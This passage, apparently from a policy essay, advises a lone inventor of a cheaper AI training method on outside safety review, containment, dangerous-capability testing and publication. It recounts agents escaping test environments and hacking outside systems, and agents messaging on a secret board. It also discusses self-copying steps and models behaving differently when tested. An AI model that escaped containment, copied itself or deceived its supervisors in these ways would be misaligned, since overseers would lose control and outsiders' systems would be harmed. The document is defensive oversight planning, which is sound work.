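*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also lists Irregular, which tests hacking abilities, and AVERI, which works on auditing. A university group can decide faster than an institute, since one interested professor may be enough. But universities usually want their staff to be free to publish, and showing the code to a foreign student may count as an export.

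The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments complement the work of a developer's own safety team. The inventor has no such team, so outside reviewers would have to do all of that work.

Evaluators often want more access to a model than a chat window gives them. In an early judgement on GPT-4, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation that later became METR said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could judge the model's risks reliably. More recently, METR has said that investigating an incident properly requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The inventor can grant all this more easily than a company can, because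 there is no legal department to object.

### The June order and the White House Accord

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a federal review for powerful models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

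The order doesn't limit this to large companies, so the inventor could ask too. But the threshold concerns hacking, which the prototype is probably bad at. The inventor can't check whether it meets the threshold, because the threshold is secret. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Lau and colleagues report that in July the White House sent draft standards to the leading AI companies for comment but published nothing.

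The order also schedules the review around a model's release, but the inventor has no plans to release anything. A model that can escape or be stolen is dangerous as soon as it exists. The order says that it creates no mandatory licence, so the inventor does not have to submit the model. The government does not have to review it either.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence suits an individual even less. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

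- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them
- a committee of the board that receives the reports

The inventor has no internal team or board. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not whether anyone should scale up an untested method. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

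All six companies now need an outside auditor, which may leave evaluators with little time for anyone else. California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which might eventually give the inventor a list of people to hire.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their tests had harmed outsiders. One was OpenAI, whose agent got out of a closed test environment and into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The agent used two OpenAI models, one an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that it was.

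On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues report that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Mascellino, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other people's systems, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

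The Anthropic case is the more useful warning for the inventor because it took only a misunderstanding between an outside evaluator and a developer about a cable or a setting, not a clever escape. Every organisation that joins a review adds another chance of such a mistake.

A reviewer may have to read a lot. In the OpenAI case, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to understand what had happened. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At ten seconds a message, one person would need at least 194 hours to read them all. The inventor should therefore run only one copy of a model at a time and limit how much it can write in a day.

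Axios also reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment. The inventor has the advantage of working with smaller models. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte H100. The inventor can therefore test it on one machine with no network hardware, which is a much stronger barrier than software that blocks connections. Before the model is loaded, someone who didn't set up the machine should try to reach the internet from it. The tests should use only imitation websites and accounts.

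Training the larger models needs many networked chips, so nobody can do it on an isolated machine. Ordinary training is less risky than testing in one respect, because the model only predicts text and has no way to act. This changes if somebody connects it to tools or trains it by letting it carry out tasks, so the panel should forbid both on rented chips.

An escape could also bring legal trouble. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Before the first test, the inventor can ask a lawyer whether an accident could lead to charges.

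### Whether a small test is safe

Whether limited compute makes a test safe, as the sceptical forum commenter argued, depends on the size of the run. For the inventor's smallest models, the argument is convincing. Even if the method really saves a factor of 100, the 1-billion-parameter model corresponds to a standard run of 1.2 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and people have used far stronger models for years. The argument weakens as the runs grow, because the size that matters is

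effective compute = operations used × saving over the standard method

The 30-billion-parameter run costs $225,000, which looks small compared with what a company spends on a run. With a hundredfold saving, it would match a standard run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, half of GPT-4's compute. If the saving grows with size and reaches a thousandfold, the same run would match more than five times GPT-4's compute. A limit on money or raw compute would not distinguish between these cases, so the panel has to measure the saving again at every size.

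The commenter's critics were right that small runs can be a poor guide to large ones, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that copying itself to another computer takes a model 20 steps, and that it has to get every step right:

chance of success = (chance of getting one step right)²⁰

| Chance per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in a million |
| 80 percent | 1 percent |
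| 95 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent |

A tester who scored each step would have seen the trend from the start, while counting only complete successes would have shown almost nothing for the first two models and then a sudden jump. The AI Security Institute uses this approach for loss of control, splitting abilities such as self-copying into parts and testing each part separately. It has built 50 tasks for self-copying alone.

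This makes small tests more informative, but only about abilities that somebody has thought of and divided into steps. A model might also find a route with three steps instead of 20. Small tests are therefore good for discovering that a project should stop, but they provide only weak evidence that the next size up is safe. They also create a hazard, because each success gives the inventor another reason to continue and gives anyone who hears of it a reason to copy the work.

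### Choosing the panel and signing an agreement

The term sheet described earlier provides $150,000 for three reviewers over two years. That could pay each of them $40,000 and leave $30,000 for a lawyer.

The three should disagree about AI. One might be an engineer who has trained large models and expects the method to fail at scale. Another might study how people could lose control of AI, and the third might be a computer security specialist with no strong opinion about AGI. None of them should work for an AI company or own a large stake in one. The university researcher who first reproduced the result should not serve, because their reputation now depends on that result.

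Differing views among reviewers matter because of how the panel votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a harmless one, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | A dangerous run goes ahead | A harmless run stops |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Two of three must approve | 10 percent | 3 percent |
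| All three must approve | 0.8 percent | 27 percent |

Requiring all three to approve is the better rule here, since stopping a harmless project wastes some time and money, while approving a dangerous one could do far more harm. But three people who think alike will make the same mistakes, and the chance that all three wrongly approve then rises from 0.8 percent back towards 20 percent.

The inventor can also make the review unreliable by choosing the panel. On these numbers, an inventor who replaced every reviewer who objected would need to ask only about 15 people to find three who would approve a dangerous run. Instead, the funder and a professional society could each propose names, and the inventor could reject one or two for a stated conflict of interest. The panel should keep a record of everyone asked and their answers, and show it to the funder.

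Before anyone reads the method, the inventor, the funder and the reviewers sign an agreement on three subjects.

**Scope.** The agreement lists the questions the panel will answer and the largest model it covers. Approval of a 10-billion-parameter run does not extend to one of 30 billion. The agreement also has to define what approval means. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the British science ministry (DSIT), states that the institute will not declare any system safe or take responsibility for releasing one. The inventor's reviewers should set the same limits, and the inventor should not tell an investor that the reviewers have certified anything.

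**Secrecy.** AI companies mainly worry that an evaluator will let a model's weights get out. For the inventor, protecting the training method matters more, and most of the tests can be run without it. The three reviewers and the second laboratory's engineer need to read the method, but a hired evaluator needs only the finished model. Sharing the method with an evaluator's team of five too would raise the chance of a leak from the 30 percent given earlier to 46 percent.

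Hurel and colleagues name seven security risks of outside review, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. They recommend giving evaluators only the access the job needs, for a limited time. The inventor can close every evaluator's account on the day the tests finish.

The agreement could copy some habits from METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. Staff practise answering awkward questions, keep a log of slips, and watch for revealing meeting titles on the screens outside rooms. They also avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, since that helps people guess which ones they do have. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR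 believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

METR and Apollo also depend on good relations with the companies that would most want the inventor's method. The agreement should explicitly bar evaluators from mentioning the project to those companies.

Any reviewer, or the engineer running a test, may stop it at once without giving a reason. The engineer should not have to persuade a committee in an emergency. Restarting the test requires the consent of all three reviewers.

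### From the paper design to the first runs

The panel starts by reading a written description of the method. This takes little time or money, and it is the last chance to spot a danger before anyone tries the method. Each reviewer should write down an opinion before hearing the others', so that the most confident reviewer doesn't sway the rest.

The reviewers' most important question is whether the method only makes training cheaper or also changes what the finished system does. A cheaper version of an ordinary language model has far more precedents than a system that keeps learning while people use it, and test results for the second kind may be out of date within days. If the design can rewrite its own code or set itself new goals, the panel should allow nothing above 100 million parameters until it has seen a plan for controlling the system. The reviewers also list the worst plausible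 results of each run and decide which test would detect each result earliest.

The second laboratory then repeats the smallest experiment, the $15 comparison at 100 million parameters. If the saving does not appear, the project ends. Otherwise, the laboratory moves on to 300 million parameters and then to the full comparison at 1 billion.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specified harmful things. For the inventor's models, the relevant things are attacking computer systems, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, copying themselves, deceiving the people who supervise them, and improving AI.

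The basic testing software is free. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* describes Inspect, a program that gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The government made it available to start-ups and universities as well as to companies. Good tasks are harder to obtain. The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare their models for them, and nobody should give an amateur a set of questions about making weapons. The inventor therefore needs a hired evaluator for this part of the test.

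Chip time is a minor expense. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to write a billion tokens. That takes 14 hours on an H100 and costs $42. Even if chip utilization is only a tenth of what it is in training, the cost is $420. People cost much more. A reasonable guess is $100,000 for an evaluator's work on two or three models, which could come from the $625,000 set aside in the term sheet for staff, security and failed runs.

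Some of that money should pay for experts who try to get the most out of the model. The AI Security Institute has found that quick automatic tests often fail to show the most a model can do, so it also asks specialists in AI and hacking to work with the model directly. A model that has only learned to predict text may fail a task because it does not follow instructions, and it might score very differently after an evaluator fine-tunes it for a few hours.

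Rare behaviour is hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its attempts, then

chance of missing it in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model does the dangerous thing 1 percent of the time, 100 tests have a 37 percent chance of missing it, and 300 tests have a 5 percent chance. If thousands of people used that model every day, it would do the dangerous thing many times a day. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, according to Apollo Research's blog. Reviewers should therefore put more weight on what a model can do than on how well it behaved in tests.

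### Limits for each larger run

The panel writes down the conditions for each size before anyone trains a model of that size. The table assumes the saving stays at a hundredfold. Of the six runs at 3 and at 10 billion parameters, three use each method.

| Parameters | Runs and cost | Standard training it would match | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Full comparison, $25,000 | 4 percent of GPT-3's | The saving is at least tenfold |
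| 3 billion | Six runs, $13,500 | A third of GPT-3's | Scores on dangerous tasks stay within the forecast |
| 10 billion | Six runs, $150,000 | Four times GPT-3's | The same, and the model cannot copy itself |
| 30 billion | One run, $225,000 | Half of GPT-4's | The same, and the forecast for the next size is below the limit |
| 100 billion | One run, $2.5 million | Six times GPT-4's | The panel approves at every pause |

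The forecast is the most useful part. Suppose the evaluator has 50 tasks that are steps in a model copying itself. The 1-billion-parameter model completes two of them, and the next two larger models complete four and eight. The panel forecasts that the 30-billion-parameter model will complete 16. It also decides in advance that a result above 22 would mean the panel no longer understands the method and the test must stop.

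If the score is indeed 16, the same trend gives 32 at 100 billion parameters. If the panel had set an absolute limit of 25 tasks, it should refuse the large run, even though every model so far has met the panel's conditions. An inventor will find the refusal easier to accept if they agreed to the limit in writing beforehand than if they first hear of it after two years' work.

Testing only the finished model may reveal problems too late. Apollo Research argues that tests on final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The inventor could similarly let one reviewer see the training records as training runs.

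The large run also needs pauses for testing. It takes 35 days on 1,000 chips, and the engineer could stop every three and a half days to save a copy, which makes nine pauses. If each lasts 12 hours, the idle chips cost $36,000 per pause and $324,000 in total. That adds 13 percent to the $2.5 million, and the term sheet does not cover it. Training through the tests would save this money, but by the time a model failed, it would have trained for another half day and become more capable than the copy the evaluator tested.

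By this stage the inventor may not be the right person to run the project. A 100-billion-parameter model that performs as well as the inventor expects would be worth stealing, and a programmer with rented chips cannot protect it from a foreign intelligence service. The panel could make approval conditional on moving the run to a government laboratory or another secure site, even though the inventor would lose some control.

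### Deciding what to publish

The panel should make separate decisions about continuing the work and publishing the method, because a method can be safe to test and still be unsafe to publish. Apollo Research has a suitable default for the inventor, which is to start every new project at the strictest level of secrecy and require anyone who wants to relax it to make the case.

The panel might publish some findings and keep others private. If the method fails at 10 billion parameters, publishing the failure would spare other people the same work. If it succeeds, a warning that compute thresholds may stop working could help legislators without revealing how to train anything, though competitors would also learn that a large saving in compute is possible. The panel could privately give the government institutes tests and safeguards that work on the new models.

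The panel should revisit the question every six months. If a company announces the same method, secrecy no longer achieves much, and the inventor's test results might be the best available evidence about the method's dangers.

### If nobody will review it, or the reviewers say no

The inventor may fail to find three reviewers. If one in ten people agrees, the inventor will have to write to about 30, and emailing the details to 30 strangers is close to publishing them. The first message should therefore ask only whether the person would consider a paid, confidential review of a training experiment.

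Most people who decline to review the method will do so for lack of time, so a refusal usually isn't evidence against it. The inventor should still ask each of them for a reason, because if five people independently point out the same flaw, their answers amount to a review.

If the inventor cannot find a panel, they can still run public tests with Inspect on a disconnected computer, using models of up to 1 billion parameters, but they should not train anything larger. This rule is hard on an inventor whose method works but who cannot find reviewers, but without it, people could skip the review by failing to find any. The inventor can then either keep the method private or ask a government institute again with any new evidence from the small models.

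A panel's refusal is a harder problem because the inventor can ignore it. The government institutes leave decisions about release to developers, and a private evaluator has only the powers in its contract. The agreement with the funder makes it expensive for the inventor to defy the panel but doesn't prevent it.

The panel can make a secret run harder. It can send its verdict to the funder and to a named official on the same day, so that people outside the project know what the inventor has been advised not to do. The project's chip-rental account can require a second person's approval for any large order. The inventor could open another account, but 1,000 chips for 35 days is an unusual purchase for an individual, and an official who had read the verdict would understand its likely purpose.
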